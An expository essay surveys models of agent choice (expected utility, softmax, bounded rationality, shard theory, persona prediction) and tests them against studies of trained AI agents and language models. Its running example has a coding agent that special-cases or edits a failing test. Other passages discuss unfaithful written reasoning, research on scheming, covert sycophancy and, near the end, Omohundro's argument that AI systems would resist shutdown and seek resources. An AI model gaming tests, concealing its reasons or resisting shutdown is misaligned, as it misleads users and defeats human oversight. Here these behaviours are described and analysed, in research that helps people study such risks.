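# Models of bounded agents and how well they predict trained AI behavior

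## Trained agents and the test a model of them must pass

A model of an agent is a theory of how it will choose. Economists built such models for people choosing between gambles, psychologists revised them when real people chose differently, and AI researchers now apply both the original and revised models to trained agents. These are neural networks that choose actions in a sequence of situations and learned how to choose through training, either by reinforcement learning or as language models. Nobody wrote down the rules by which such a network chooses, and a person can't read them from its billions of numerical weights, so predicting what it will do in a situation no one has tried requires a theory. Every real agent is also bounded, meaning that it has limited information, time and computing power, and the theories disagree mostly about how those limits affect its choices.

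### How training makes an agent

A user gives a coding agent a software project and a bug report. The agent reads some files, edits the code and runs the project's test suite, and one test fails. It can now look for the cause, add a special case that makes this one test pass, edit the test itself, or stop and report the failure. Its choice depends on its policy, which is the rule, stored in the network's weights, that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

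A language model's policy chooses tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, map this onto reinforcement learning. The situation is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the new situation is the same text with that token added. While the model is only writing, all the randomness comes from its token probabilities. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, distinguishes a bare model, which turns a prompt into a response and keeps nothing, from an agent, which runs in a persistent loop where it perceives, reasons, acts and carries memory forward. For the coding agent, the surrounding software runs each command and adds the output, including the failed test, to the text.

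Developers make the policy in stages. In pretraining, the training algorithm uses a huge body of text to adjust the network's weights so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the result as a base model, generally not yet suited to practical use. Post-training then shapes it into an assistant or agent. Usually the network first imitates example responses and then goes through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the network makes attempts, a grader gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the algorithm changes the weights to make well-rewarded actions more probable. The grader may be a second network trained on human comparisons, a language model acting as judge, or a program that checks the answer.

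For coding agents, the usual reward is 1 if the final code passes every hidden test and 0 otherwise. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses an algorithm that samples several attempts at the same bug and gives each a credit equal to its reward minus the average reward of the others. If two of eight attempts pass, each passing attempt gets 1 − 1/7 = 6/7 and each failing attempt gets 0 − 2/7 = −2/7. The algorithm then raises the probability of the tokens in the passing attempts and lowers the probability of those in the failing ones. If all eight fail, every credit is zero and the policy learns nothing from that bug, even if one attempt came very close.

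An obvious fix for the all-or-nothing reward is to reward the agent for the share of tests that pass. When Xu and colleagues tried this, performance collapsed during training. They point out that most tests in a suite pass before the agent has changed anything, so the penalty for breaking something can outweigh the reward for progress and discourage changes. Their own method gives more weight to tests that fewer attempts pass, and also gives credit for good intermediate versions of the code. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, it raised the share a 30-billion-parameter model solved at the first attempt from 26.0% to 38.3%, compared with 34.6% for the all-or-nothing reward. Both methods used the same starting network and training bugs. Because the way developers combine test results affects performance, knowing only that an agent was rewarded for passing tests is not enough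 to predict much about it.

Many current agents also write out reasoning before they act. The same policy produces this text, which then becomes part of the situation in which the agent picks its next command and affects its choices. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models choosing between gambles followed expected value almost completely when they reasoned in writing first. Without the reasoning, their choices were noisy and sometimes ignored the probabilities. But the reasoning is not always a full record of why the agent acted. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique from the UK AI Security Institute, cites experiments in which a planted hint often switched a model's answer, while the written reasoning acknowledged the hint only 20–30% of the time. If the coding agent writes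 that it will fix the root cause, that is decent evidence about its next command, but it doesn't establish what produced that command.

### Norm, as-if description, mechanism

The claim that a coding agent maximizes its chance of passing the tests can be a standard for ideal choice, a description of the agent's behavior, or a statement about what happens inside its network. Arguments about AI agents often shift between these meanings.

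Read as a norm, it gives the best action for an agent with that aim. Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define the perfectly rational action as the one with the highest true value, meaning the total reward expected from that point on if all later choices are the best ones. An agent's loss is the difference between that highest value and the value of the action it takes. If looking for the cause of the failed test has a value of 0.7 and special-casing it has a value of 0.4, an agent that special-cases loses 0.3. No behavior can refute the norm, since a bad choice counts as a loss. To make predictions, Qian and colleagues had to add claims about when losses would grow or shrink, for example that they grow when the environment changes between training and use. The results of experiments in two small simulated worlds were consistent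 with these claims.

A descriptive model is an account of how an agent actually behaves, and a cautious one makes no claims about the agent's internal workings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) separates the modest claim that people choose as if they attached utilities and probabilities to outcomes from the bolder claim that they really have such degrees of desire and belief. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold makes food scarce. This description helps an observer guess what bears will do as the climate warms, regardless of what happens in the bear's brain.

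Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that such descriptions fit too easily. In a maze with no cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse wandering at random is indistinguishable from one pursuing cheese. They conclude that goal-directedness measures only the fit between a formal model and a system, and is not an objective property. They may well be right, but an as-if account needs only fit, as long as the fit also holds in mazes with cheese.

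The most ambitious reading is the mechanistic one, which holds that something inside the network represents outcomes, compares them and selects among them. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the corresponding view of human preferences, that they are as real as electrons and not just a way of redescribing behavior. In a neural network, researchers can look for such a process directly. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, move through grid mazes towards a goal. They also trained probes, which are classifiers that read information off a network's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of the agent's position and the goal, along with plans several steps long. The activity held more information about the layout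 and later steps before the model wrote out its reasoning, and more about the next move afterwards.

When Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in the maze, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Describing the agent as heading for the goal with occasional slips is therefore fairly accurate, but it leaves out the direction of the slips. The probes are also limited, because finding a map inside the network doesn't establish that the agent uses it to choose its moves.

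Cognitive scientists have long sorted such claims into three levels, following the neuroscientist David Marr, and Ku and colleagues apply these levels to language models. The computational level covers the problem a system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps that approximate that solution, and the implementation level covers the units and weights that carry them out. For the coding agent, "it produces patches that pass tests" is a computational claim. Whether it compares candidate patches or matches the error message to a familiar repair is an algorithmic question, and which units do the matching is a question of implementation.

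A claim at one level can be informative without claims at the others. Pretraining adjusts a network to predict probable text, so a computational analysis predicts that language models will do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where how common it is should not matter. Results from GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, fit this prediction. When asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, a number that people write less often.

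### Five accounts of one failed test

In the ideal-rationality view, the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The coding agent would respond to the failed test by weighing every possible repair by how likely it is to work and how good the result would be, then choosing the best.

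Four descriptive rivals are based on the premise that real agents don't do this. In Herbert Simon's bounded rationality, agents have limited information, time and computing power, so they satisfice, meaning they take the first option that is good enough, often using a shortcut. The coding agent would submit the first patch that made the test pass, even if a little more searching would have found a better one.

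Resource-rational analysis still assumes that an agent optimizes, but explains its behavior as the best use of limited computation. On this account, the coding agent keeps reasoning only as long as the benefit of more reasoning outweighs the computation it takes.

Shard theory describes the policy as a set of influences on decisions, called shards, that past reward has strengthened and that certain contexts activate. On this view, a failed test would trigger the responses that earned reward after failed tests in training, and an unfamiliar kind of error message might trigger others.

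The last competing account treats the agent as a predictor that acts out its own predictions. For a language model, these are usually predictions about a persona, a character the model has learned to simulate. If the coding agent's persona is a certain kind of programmer, it would do whatever it predicts that kind of programmer would do next.

All five models allow for the agent fixing the bug, so a fix is almost no evidence of which model is right. Their predictions differ when someone keeps the same bug but changes the penalty for thinking, the wording of the error or the description of the programmer.

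### Turning values into probabilities

A trained agent given the same failed test twenty times will not do the same thing twenty times. Several of the accounts therefore need a rule that connects the value of an option to the probability of choosing it, and the common one is the softmax choice rule:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta V(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta V(b)}}$$

Here $V(a)$ is the value of option $a$, the sum runs over all options $b$, and $\beta$ sets how consistently the agent picks the better option. With the earlier values of 0.7 for finding the cause and 0.4 for special-casing, and $\beta = 5$, the agent looks for the cause with probability $e^{3.5}/(e^{3.5} + e^{2}) \approx 33.1/(33.1 + 7.4)$, or about 82%. At $\beta = 0$ it would choose each option half the time, and at $\beta = 20$ it would look for the cause 99.8% of the time. With two options, the probabilities depend only on the gap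 in value multiplied by $\beta$, here 0.3 × 5 = 1.5.

Training often uses the same formula. The Bradley–Terry model, which Yang and colleagues describe as the typical basis for reward models trained on human comparisons, is a softmax over the scores of two responses. Language models also use a softmax to turn scores into token probabilities, but this is not evidence that they choose by value, because a token's score may be unrelated to how good the outcome would be.

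### When an account has predicted something

A softmax rule can match any single rate strictly between 0 and 100%, because each rate corresponds to some scaled value gap. Suppose the agent looked for the cause in 82% of runs. A theorist could fit that rate perfectly with a gap of 1.5, but could have fit 60% equally well with a gap of about 0.4, or 3% with a negative gap. The fitted gap therefore only restates the observed rate in other units.

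This is easier to fall for when the model is stated in words. "The agent does what it values most" can explain a proper fix (it values working code), an edited test (it values a green result) and an early stop (it values saving effort). Nobody could have used these explanations to predict which behavior would occur, though each sounds plausible on its own.

A useful model of a trained agent must make its predictions before anyone sees the data, and those predictions must rule out some possible results. They must also differ from the predictions of rival models in the case being tested, and be accurate on data that nobody used to fit the model.

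The softmax theorist can meet most of this with little extra work. The theorist keeps the gap of 1.5 from the first set of runs, gives the agent a third option, editing the test, and assumes that it has the same value as special-casing. The rule then predicts that the agent will choose to find the cause 69% of the time and each of the other options about 15% of the time. Whatever value the third option has, the ratio between the original two must stay at about 4.5 to 1. If the new option draws its share mostly from special-casing, because the two are similar tricks, the ratio changes and the rule in this form is wrong.

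Bellot and colleagues define an AI system as weakly predictable in a new situation if an observer can rule out at least one decision, given everything the system has done so far and an assumption that it understands the effects of its actions in the old situation. A system can fail to be even weakly predictable. In their example, a medical AI has learned the exact effects of two treatments and then meets patients whose blood pressure a second drug has fixed. One inner model of the world that fits all the earlier data gives an average outcome of 0.8 for treatment 1 and 0.2 for treatment 0. Another that fits the same data gives 0.4 for treatment 1 and 0.8 for treatment 0, so the observer cannot tell which treatment the AI will favor. Inferring an AI's goals poses a similar problem, since many different goals fit the same behavior.

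Research on ape language shows why a model should have to predict something its rivals do not. Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The chimpanzee Nim produced long strings of signs, and enthusiasts took such strings for sentences. A more mundane hypothesis, that apes sign more or less at random until they get food, fitted the anecdotes just as well. Herb Terrace, who led the Nim project, systematically reviewed the recordings and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Likewise, before concluding that the coding agent edited a test file because it planned to cheat, researchers should check whether it also edits tests when the bug report plainly describes the test as out of date, or when nothing depends on the result.

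*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) includes a good example of testing an explanation of a model's behavior. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, read a script with a function randomNum(max, min) and misstated the range of numbers it returns in 26 of 30 responses. One explanation is that the parameter names misled the model. If so, renaming them to a and b should remove the error, which would persist if the model were generally weak at arithmetic. After the renaming, the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses. Because the explanation summarizes the results of several such edits, a stricter test would use a new pair of names chosen after the explanation was written. Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether three tools for reading a network's internal activity helped a forecaster predict the effects of edits like this one. None of them beat reading the transcript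 alone, so examining a model's mechanism does not necessarily improve prediction.

Explanations can also seem more useful than they are. In *Predictive Credit*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model forecast the results of planned machine-learning experiments, with and without an explanation of why the planned change should matter. In 72 cases built on chemical toxicity data, the explanations reduced disagreement among repeated forecasts of the same result by 64.5%, but the average error barely changed, from 0.0206 to 0.0204. In a separate check, supplying a mechanism known to be correct did reduce the error, so the method can detect a real gain.

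## Expected utility and consistent choices

A softmax rule needs a value for each option, but some patterns of choice don't fit any set of values. Suppose that, when comparing two options at a time, the coding agent prefers a proper fix to an honest failure report, the report to a special-cased test, and the special-cased test to the proper fix. The fix would then need a higher value than the report, the report a higher value than the special-cased test, and the special-cased test a higher value than the fix, which is impossible. Expected utility theory specifies how consistent an agent's choices must be for such values to exist.

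### What the axioms require

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out the conditions in the 1940s. In their theory, an agent chooses between lotteries, and a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The agent's preferences must satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
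- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B. This rules out an outcome so bad that the agent would refuse even the tiniest chance of it.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C, and the same goes for any other odds. C is equally likely either way, so it should make no difference.

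Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent meets all four conditions exactly when there is a utility function $u$, which gives each outcome a number, such that for any lotteries $L$ and $M$

$$L \succ M \iff \sum_o p_L(o)\,u(o) > \sum_o p_M(o)\,u(o)$$

Here $\succ$ means "is preferred to" and $p_L(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ in lottery $L$. Only the zero point and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

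The axioms also provide a way to measure utilities. The coding agent's best outcome, a proper fix, is assigned a utility of 1, and its worst, a broken build, a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between an honest failure report and a gamble with a 60% chance of the fix and a 40% chance of the broken build, the report has a utility of 0.6. If the same procedure gives 0.3 for a special-cased test, a coin flip between the fix and the special-cased test has a utility of 0.65, so under the model the agent must prefer the coin flip to the report. That choice wasn't used to measure the utilities, so it tests the model, and the agent might well refute it by choosing the report.

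The theorem puts no limits on what the agent wants. It also doesn't require the agent to calculate anything, since it is about the pattern of choices. And it allows for caution, because an agent that gains less utility from each extra dollar will turn down many gambles that would make money on average.

### The money pump and its limits

The usual argument that an agent should satisfy the axioms is that it would otherwise lose money. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a cent for any swap it prefers. It starts with A and pays a cent to swap it for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It has A again but is three cents poorer, and whoever is trading with it can repeat the cycle. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) describe the practical risk that a counterparty can keep extracting wealth from a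 person who delegates decisions to a language model whose choices run in a cycle.

The money pump shows only that an agent with cyclic preferences will lose money if it judges each trade on its own and meets someone who offers the trades in the right order. If no training task includes such a sequence, the reward does nothing to remove the cycle. This leaves a gap in the argument, made by some writers on AI risk, that useful AI systems will not be exploitable, so they will maximize expected utility and therefore seek power.

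An agent can also avoid exploitation without ranking every option. Suppose a coding agent has no preference between a fast program and a readable one. It prefers the fast program to a slightly slower version, but also has no preference between the slower version and the readable program. This means it isn't indifferent between the fast and readable programs, since an indifferent agent would prefer the readable program to the slower version. A trader could offer the agent the readable program in exchange for the fast one, then the slower version in exchange for the readable one. Accepting both trades would leave the agent worse off. The agent can prevent this by never accepting something worse than an option it has already given up, which rules out the second trade. Its choices then depend on its history, because it would have accepted that trade if it had started with the readable program.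 The agent violates completeness and has no single utility function over programs, but traders still can't exploit it.

A more serious problem is that a utility function over whole histories can fit any behavior. For any policy, we can assign a utility of 1 to every history in which each action is one the policy would take, and 0 to every other history. The policy maximizes this utility function. In this sense, a robot that only twitches and a coding agent that deletes files at random are both expected utility maximizers. A utility function that may change with every new context can also fit any behavior.

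This freedom also weakens the forecast about dangerous AI, because an agent can have preferences about its own conduct. A trading agent could assign high utility to profits from legal trades and none to other profits. A chess program that considers only legal moves plays at a superhuman level without any preferences about the world outside the game.

To make the expected utility model testable, a theorist has to specify beforehand which outcomes have utilities and which features of a situation must not affect them, such as the order or labels of the options. The model then rules out cyclic preferences, choices that reverse when two options swap positions, and lotteries valued differently from the probability-weighted average of their prizes' values. Researchers have tested language models for all three.

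### Fitting utilities to language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed pairs of these to 18 open and 5 proprietary models, including leading systems of 2024. They described the two options as observations about the state of the world, asked which implied state the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, to estimate the probability that the model would choose each one.

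They then fitted a model in which the utility of an outcome varies around an average from one question to the next. Outcome $x$ has an average utility $m_x$ and a variance $v_x$. The chance of choosing $x$ over $y$ depends on the gap between their averages, measured against the combined noise:

$$z = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}$$

The cumulative normal distribution then converts $z$ into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, $z$ equals 1 and the language model is predicted to choose $x$ about 84% of the time. This rule is much like the softmax rule, but with normally distributed noise. The fit uses two numbers per outcome, so 500 outcomes require 1,000 numbers and form 124,750 pairs. With so few numbers for so many pairs, the fit could easily have failed on pairs the team held back.

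Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models chose more consistently. Their choices were more decisive, and the utilities fitted to those choices more accurately predicted choices left out of the fitting. To test transitivity, the researchers drew random triples of outcomes and estimated how often the preferences formed a cycle. Choosing by coin flip would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, but the estimated rate fell below 1% in the largest models.

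The lottery test is closer to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. In larger models, the utility of a lottery was closer to the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. This also held when the question gave no probabilities, so the model had to judge them itself. One such lottery was a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election, with victories by particular candidates as the outcomes. Another test used free-form questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time, which is well above chance for a long list of paintings but leaves many answers unexplained.

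The result that drew the most attention was a set of exchange rates between goods. For each kind of good, the team fitted the curve $U(N) = a \ln N + b$, where $N$ is the quantity, and then calculated which quantities of two goods had equal utility. In the curves fitted for GPT-4o, roughly ten lives in the United States had the same utility as one in Japan.

A critic who reran parts of the experiment objected that the models were comparing pieces of news. A report that someone was saved from a disease also reveals that the person had it, which may be worse news about one country than about another. A model could therefore prefer one report to the other without valuing one life above the other. When the critic's prompt made clear that the model was choosing which group to save, the gaps between countries shrank sharply. The study's first author replied that the wording was meant to have models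 compare states of the world, and that specifying that the people would otherwise die had changed the utilities little. He agreed that the models have no single utility function, and said that letting them reason first brought the exchange rates much closer to one to one.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested the effect of wording by translating the questions into six other languages, rephrasing them, changing the option labels, adding typos and placing them after long software logs. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the rankings from the different versions were highly correlated. This is good evidence that the rankings are stable, but much weaker evidence for the exchange rates, because those depend exponentially on gaps in utility. If the utility curves of two goods are equally steep, halving the gap that produces a 10-to-1 rate reduces the rate to about 3 to 1, but would barely change a correlation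 across hundreds of outcomes.

The order of the options sometimes affected which outcome a model chose. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" regardless of which outcome was listed first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". The team interprets this as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't allow it, and averages the results from both orders, so a model that always answers "A" is counted as choosing each outcome half the time. Utilities fitted to the averaged data predicted held-back choices markedly better, which supports the interpretation.

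### Single-token choice is a random-utility model

Buchanan and Foster studied the same kind of forced choice more directly. They prove that a language model's softmax over its token scores, called logits, is exactly equivalent to the random-utility model that economists have used for decades to study choices such as how people travel to work. In that model, each option $i$ has a fixed utility $u_i$ plus random noise, and the agent takes whichever total is highest:

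$$U_i = u_i + \tau\,\epsilon_i$$

For a language model, $u_i$ is the logit and $\tau$ is the temperature, which controls how random the output is. The noise $\epsilon_i$ follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve.

The equivalence takes only a few lines to derive. Set $\tau = 1$ and suppose that option $i$ draws the noise value $x$. Another option $j$ stays below it with probability $\exp(-e^{-x}e^{u_j-u_i})$. Multiplying these probabilities together for all the other options, and then by the Gumbel density of $x$, which is $e^{-x}\exp(-e^{-x})$, gives

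$$P(i) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-x}\exp\!\Big(-e^{-x}\sum_j e^{u_j-u_i}\Big)\,dx = \frac{1}{\sum_j e^{u_j-u_i}} = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

which is the softmax. With a gap of one logit between two options, the model picks the better one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. An economist studying people has to estimate the utilities from their choices. With an open model, a researcher can read them off directly.

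The proof holds even for an untrained network, so whether a model has preferences depends on whether the logit of the label "A" follows the option "A" stands for when the prompt changes. To test this, Buchanan and Foster offered twelve models pairs of investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation. The models had to answer with a single token and no reasoning.

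All twelve models favored a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both. Their choices were also largely transitive. When two choices implied a third, the third agreed in 86% of cases for Claude 4.5 Haiku and in at least 95% for every other model.

Other irrelevant features also affected the models' choices. When both labels stood for the same portfolio, nine of the twelve models put more than 95% of the probability on one label. This does not harm the user, since the portfolios are identical, and it is consistent with the idea that models choose by position when they are indifferent.

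A softmax with fixed values predicts that adding a third option leaves the odds between the original two unchanged. When Buchanan and Foster added a portfolio that was worse than both of the others on return and risk, those odds changed in every model. On their scale, where 1 means no change, Llama 3.1 8B came closest with an average of 0.92, which corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 1.2. Gemma 4 31B averaged 0.12, or a factor of about 15. A model's ranking of options is therefore much more stable than the strength of its preferences, and the difference matters most when two options are close.

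Within these limits, a simple utility function described the choices well: $V = \mu - \beta R$, where $\mu$ is the expected return, $R$ is the standard deviation squared plus the return squared, and $\beta$ measures dislike of risk. Every model had a positive $\beta$, from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. At $\beta = 0.003$, a portfolio with a 12% return and a 35% standard deviation has a higher value than one with 8% and 20%, but at 0.011 it has a lower value. A client who said nothing about risk would therefore get a different portfolio depending on which model made the decision. Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two chosen values of $\beta$, and its later choices matched both targets closely, so developers can set this preference deliberately.

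### Preferred outcomes do not improve the work

A person who cares about an outcome usually works harder to bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether preferences measured in language models have this effect. They fitted utilities for seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, over four kinds of outcome: saving people of different religions, saving people of different countries, saving animals of different species, and enacting political policies. On average, the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting.

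The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese passages into English. The prompt for each task described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas, if the model's entry won. Each comparison used two entries for the same task, one written for an outcome in the top third of that model's own ranking and one for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models judged the two entries in both orders without seeing the promised outcomes, and the majority decided. More than half of the 8,400 comparisons were ties.

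Leaving out ties, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

A null result like this could mean that the judges can't recognize better work, or that the models can't produce it. To check, Zhou and Ackerman kept the competition, offered funding for a children's hospital as the prize in both versions, and added a strong appeal for effort to one of them. That version won 76.8% of the time, with a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. Calling the model "world-class" at the task instead of "skilled" gave a 61.2% win rate. Entries written for deliberately harmful prizes, such as research into bioweapons aimed at ethnic groups, were worse than those written when the prompt promised nothing, winning only 40.5% of the time even after the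 researchers removed refusals.

They also checked whether the preferred outcomes were not attractive enough, in which case the win rate should rise as the gap in utility grows. The fitted slope was 0.0040 (interval −0.0123 to 0.0203). When they compared outcomes of varying utility with no prize at all, it was 0.0047 (interval −0.0060 to 0.0154). Neither slope differs reliably from zero. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference either. The models could have done better, because their work for preferred outcomes was no better than work they had easily surpassed in response to an appeal for effort.

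The one exception was the tenth of comparisons with the largest utility gaps, where entries for the preferred outcome won 57.3% of the time. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the same study, this result came entirely from the political policies and seems to reflect worse work for disliked policies, much like the effect of harmful prizes.

A commenter on the post objected that the models can probably tell the scenario is fake. A sponsor would not fund panda conservation because a chatbot wrote a good essay about bike lanes, and a model that recognizes this has no reason to try harder. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* replies that harmful prizes did change the models' work when offered in the same kind of prompt, and that the models' written reasoning showed belief in the scenario much more often than suspicion. The written reasoning is evidence against the objection, though it is an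 incomplete record. The harmful prizes are weaker evidence, because post-training teaches models to react to mentions of bioweapons, and this reaction might not depend on believing that anyone will fund the research. The objection therefore remains open for the prizes, but it also applies to the original forced choices, which were at least as artificial.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made the choices less hypothetical. They gave pairs of tasks to 20 models from ten providers, and each model had to name its choice on the first line and then start that task.

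In one experiment, models chose between doing a task on a certain number of items and doing it on twice as many. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically or converting numbers to Roman numerals, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors or crossword clues. When tedious and creative tasks required the same length of output, models usually chose the smaller number of items more often for the tedious ones. A general reluctance to write long answers would have affected both kinds equally. The difference was larger in more capable models, especially among those that always reason before answering, where its correlation with a general index of capability was 0.83. The experiment doesn't rule out the possibility that models chose fewer items partly because they had learned that long lists of conversions invite mistakes.

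In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer, mostly real ones from the website Quora. They tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues estimated this effect at 310 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings, which means a model would pick such a question over one that was otherwise the same only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because a model that avoids the question never has to flatter or disappoint anyone. The labels are a weak point, because the models themselves rated how unwelcome an honest answer would be, and their ratings agreed only moderately. The models also preferred questions written to draw out the abstract, reflective essays they produce when told to write whatever they like.

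On the Quora questions, more capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the rate of cycles. This extends the trend in *Utility Engineering* to choices that the models had to act on. But a model that often picks the first option will produce cycles for that reason alone. Without the models with a strong position bias, the correlation was −0.60 on the Quora questions but only −0.25 on a set of professional work tasks, which can't be distinguished from zero with 13 models. Wang and colleagues prefer the full results, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable for judging whether someone could exploit a model, but the filtered results, which are mixed, are more informative about whether more capable models have more consistent values.

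### How both results can hold

Two experiments on whether models' preferences affect their behavior got different results, but they also measured different things. Wang and colleagues let the model choose its task and found preferences that affected the choice. Zhou and Ackerman assigned the task, so a preference could only affect how well the model wrote, and they found preferences that had no such effect.

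An agent with one utility function would use it both to make forced choices and to decide how much effort to exert. If extra effort raises the chance of winning by $\delta$, its value is $\delta$ times the difference in utility between the prize and nothing, minus the disutility of the effort. A larger prize should therefore produce more effort. If effort has no disutility, the agent should do its best for any prize it values, and an appeal for effort should add nothing. The models neither worked harder for larger prizes nor did their best regardless of the prize. Unless they disbelieved the prompt, they did not write to maximize the utilities that predicted their forced choices so well.

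Training could easily produce this pattern. Post-training rewards models for following instructions, and "use the maximum care" is an instruction about the essay, while a sponsor's plans for giant pandas are not. A policy can learn to rank outcomes and to write better on request without any connection between the two. The preferences also differed, since Wang and colleagues measured preferences about text the model was about to produce, while Zhou and Ackerman measured preferences about distant events. Offering a preferred task as the prize for a good essay would help separate these explanations.

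Fitted utilities currently predict a model's answers in forced choices well, which tasks it will choose fairly well, and how hard it will work poorly. A model's unsettling ranking of nationalities is not evidence that it pursues that ranking elsewhere.

### Costs that models report and costs they act on

If preferences depend on the setting, researchers can measure them in the setting they care about. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) did this for medical diagnosis. Three models, one of them in two reasoning modes, read patient records and diagnosed a disease, ruled it out or deferred the decision. The same decision can follow from different preferences if beliefs differ, which also makes it hard to infer preferences from games. The researchers therefore asked the models separately for the probability that the patient had the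 disease, then estimated how much weight on avoiding false alarms, missed cases and deferrals best explained the decisions.

For example, suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed case and 0.5 for deferring. If the model assigns a 30% probability to the patient having the disease, the expected penalty is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for diagnosing it, 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so a consistent agent would defer.

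The inferred costs matched 61% to 82% of the models' decisions, while the costs the models stated matched only 24% to 60%. The comparison somewhat favors the inferred costs, because the team fitted them to the same decisions, and some models deferred so often that their decisions were easy to match. For Llama 4 Scout, the two methods were almost equal, at 61% and 60%. But for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the inferred costs matched 82% of decisions and the stated costs no more than 28%, so asking that model about its priorities would have been misleading.

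Yamin and colleagues also used the inferred costs to predict how changing a prompt would affect decisions. In one test, they told the models which costs to use and predicted how much their decisions would improve, as measured by those costs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvements. This rose to 0.91 when the team refitted the costs to decisions made after the instruction, so the higher figure doesn't measure advance prediction. In the other test, they gave the models accurate probabilities and assumed that the costs would stay the same. The correlation was −0.26, meaning that larger predicted improvements tended to go with smaller actual ones. Seeing an explicit probability had made the models less willing to defer, as if the cost of deferring had risen, and costs fitted to their earlier decisions could not reflect that change.

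## Planning ahead and seeking power

All the predictions so far required researchers to measure a model's preferences first. But the maximizer model also implies that an agent with almost any goal has reason to keep its options open, gain resources and avoid shutdown, because these things help it achieve that goal. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence. If it holds for trained agents, an observer could predict some of their most dangerous behavior without knowing their goals.

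### From drives to theorems

Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain drives, meaning tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk based on the paper, illustrates these drives with a chess robot. The robot can't play chess while it is off, so its utility function rates shutdown as a very bad outcome, and the robot will try to prevent it. It will also try to get more energy and matter, because they would help it play. Finally, it will protect its utility function from change, because a future version with a different goal would work against its present one.

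Omohundro relied on the money-pump argument and added that a system able to rewrite itself would remove its own inconsistencies and end up maximizing expected utility. The gaps in that argument are therefore also gaps in his case for the drives. His talk also gives no way to work out how many goals would give a system a reason to avoid shutdown.

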